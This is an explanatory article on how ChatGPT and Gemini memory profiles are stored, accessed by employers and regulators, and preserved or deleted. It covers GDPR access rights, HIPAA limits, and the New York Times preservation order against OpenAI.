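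Employees who join a Business workspace can merge their personal account into it. The merge moves their conversations and memories into the workspace and can't be undone. The parent whose toddler loves jellyfish would move that memory too, and could lose it if the workspace owner later switched memory off.

ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers can inspect much more through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, which supplies workspace records to software for audits and legal investigations. A workspace owner can authorize access to the text of conversations. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, this includes locked chats, so an employer can still read a chat that a PIN hides from someone who borrows the employee's phone. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days and advises organizations that want them for longer to download them continuously. Deleting a chat doesn't remove a copy that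 the employer has already downloaded.

Some employers have also been able to read saved memories. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* listed "memories" among the records available to workspace owners when the service launched. A third-party script, PowerShell Gallery's *Public/Get-OAIMemory.ps1*, retrieves every memory in a workspace. The security company Tenable offers a screen that lists employees' memories and lets an administrator delete one from the employee's ChatGPT.

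What employers can read now is less certain. The current documentation doesn't mention memories, and OpenAI removed the older way of retrieving conversations in June 2026. The tools were also designed for separate entries, and neither Tenable nor the script's documentation mentions a running profile. An employer with only the chat logs could see that ChatGPT had recommended a Portuguese course to an employee, but might not find the line about Lisbon that prompted it.

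OpenAI's improved memory, introduced in June 2026, is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated work. Administrators can make it available to some or all staff. But the feature falls outside OpenAI's business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires before a company handles patients' information for a hospital or clinic. OpenAI therefore tells staff not to enter patients' information when using improved memory, and project-only memory doesn't change this.

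That instruction is harder to follow than it sounds, because improved memory draws on past chats. If a nurse discussed a patient in March and the hospital made improved memory available in June, the feature could draw on chats that already contain the patient's details. OpenAI asks administrators to warn staff beforehand, but doesn't explain on the help page how to exclude older conversations.

### What European law lets users request

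European users can request the memory itself under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, drafted guidelines on this right in 2022. Hogan Lovells' *New EU guidance on GDPR right of access open for public consultation* explains that under the draft, people should get the data itself, not a description or summary. The draft also covered inferred and derived data, as do the final guidelines.

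On that reading, the right covers both the remark the user typed, "I am thinking of moving to Lisbon", and the inference in the profile, "Relocating to Lisbon (2026)". ChatGPT's memory summary wouldn't satisfy a request, since OpenAI acknowledges that the summary leaves things out, and neither would an export with the chats but no profile. The EDPB finished its guidelines before ChatGPT had memory, so applying them to a running profile is an interpretation, but a fairly direct one.

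A company doesn't always have to hand over the whole document in which the data appears, but the draft guidelines required it to provide "an unaltered copy of the personal data" in that document. The EU's Court of Justice, in a ruling quoted in Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR*, held that people can get extracts or entire documents when they need them to use their rights effectively. The exact wording matters for a running profile. "Interested in living abroad" would be a fair paraphrase of the Lisbon entry, but it would hide the mistake the user needs to challenge.

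*Tell me something new*, a legal article about rights over inferred data and profiles, identifies companies' trade secrets and other people's privacy as difficulties. Privacy is the more serious problem here, because the Lisbon entry mentions the user's partner and Garimella found that many users' saved memories mention other people. A company might need to black out some details. The trade-secret objection is weaker, because a profile mostly contains facts about one person, and Anthropic let users read Claude's profile of them in their settings for ten months.

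According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), access also lets people check whether data about them is accurate and lawfully held, which makes it easier to have the data corrected or erased under Articles 16 and 17 of the GDPR. Khemani, for example, couldn't have asked for a correction to the trip to Turkey without first knowing that it was in his profile.

The answer to a request may still come too late to explain a strange reply. ChatGPT revised Khemani's profile every few days, so a company that takes a month to respond might send a version that no longer contains the line behind the reply.

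Regulators can inspect more than users can. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them demand any personal data and information they need for an investigation. A regulator looking into the Lisbon entry could request the profile, the chats and the deletion records, and compare whichever of these the company has kept.

### Defaults that depend on the region

The user's region also affects whether a profile exists. In the UK, for example, ChatGPT's use of past chats was off by default for subscribers in 2025, while Gemini's is on, so a user there who never opens the settings could have a profile in Gemini but not in ChatGPT.

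People with a legal right to see their data don't always have the easiest way to see it. Gemini's new memory summary is officially for US users only, so a user in Germany may have to make a formal request for information that an American subscriber can read in settings.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a US court stopped OpenAI from erasing many of the chats its users had deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other news publishers joined the litigation. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work.

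The court at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and cited privacy laws that give people a right to deletion. OpenAI had still not committed to preserving such chats by 13 May, when Wang ordered it to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" and store it separately (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even when a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

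OpenAI asked for reconsideration, and Wang refused within three days. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order also covered chats that people delete for other reasons, such as those about illnesses and former partners.

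OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the affected users included people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers without an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. If someone deleted a chat about epilepsy from a Plus account that June, it would have disappeared from the account as usual, but OpenAI would have kept a copy past the normal 30 days.

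OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, the two sides agreed on two exceptions:

- OpenAI had to hold on to the data it had already set aside, unless the user's request came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The agreement gives no end date for this.
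- OpenAI also had to go on preserving chats from accounts linked to a list of web domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were.

The first exception depended on where a request came from, not on the user's nationality. The duty to keep deleted chats would not cover one that an American had sent from Lisbon, for example.

Lightcap said the remaining data came from April to September 2025. The April chats probably include some that users had deleted in the 30 days before the order and OpenAI had not yet erased. Only a small legal and security team could access the data, which OpenAI said it would not give to the Times or the court "at this time".

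The publishers did obtain other chats. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), on 5 January 2026 the court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

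By July the dispute was about whether OpenAI had kept too little. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleged that OpenAI had made billions of conversations impossible to search by deleting or compressing them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* that they also accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the publishers were still waiting for the judge to decide whether to settle the copyright claims without a trial.

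All these orders concerned chat logs. The May order mentions neither saved memories nor running profiles, although some preserved logs may contain the wording of saved memories, as data exports did. A court could presumably demand a profile in another case if it was relevant and the company still had it.

### Three meanings of "deleted"

The preservation order showed that information can stop affecting new replies, disappear from the user's account, or leave the company's servers, and that one of these can happen without the others. The table lists what OpenAI says happens in ChatGPT when no court order or other legal duty applies.

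| What the user does | Effect on new replies | In the user's account | On OpenAI's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Fewer mentions | The source stays | The source stays |
| Archives a chat | ChatGPT may still use it | It moves to the archive | It stays |
| Turns off chat history | Past chats no longer personalize replies | The chats stay | Derived details go within 30 days; the chats stay |
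| Deletes a saved memory | The entry no longer personalizes replies, but a chat might | The entry goes; the chat stays | A log may remain for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | A saved memory from it can still be used | The chat goes at once | The chat goes within 30 days |

Users can check their own accounts and test new replies, though a few replies that don't reveal a fact don't prove that it is gone. They can't inspect the servers. During the preservation order, a chat that OpenAI had erased and one it had kept for the court would have looked the same from the user's account. The user had to rely on OpenAI's statements and the court record to tell which had happened.

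### Who checks the profile inside the company

AI companies have people read some chats. Google tells Gemini users about its human reviewers, and OpenAI describes its human reviewers for teen safety. In a proposed class action filed in September 2026, two ChatGPT users alleged that outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

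To catch a mistake in a profile, a reviewer has to compare it with the chats the system used to write it. A reviewer who read only Khemani's questions about Turkey would find nothing wrong, because the mistake was only in the profile. OpenAI doesn't say on its memory help page whether its staff read running profiles, sample them for errors or keep earlier versions. It mentions a version history only for the saved list.

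Earlier versions of a profile would matter in a dispute. Suppose ChatGPT gave someone bad advice in June because of a false line in their profile, and background synthesis removed the line in July. If OpenAI had overwritten the June version, neither the user nor a regulator could recover the text the model had read. But if OpenAI kept every version, each would be another record of the user's epilepsy or former marriage, and the user would need to know those versions existed to have them erased.
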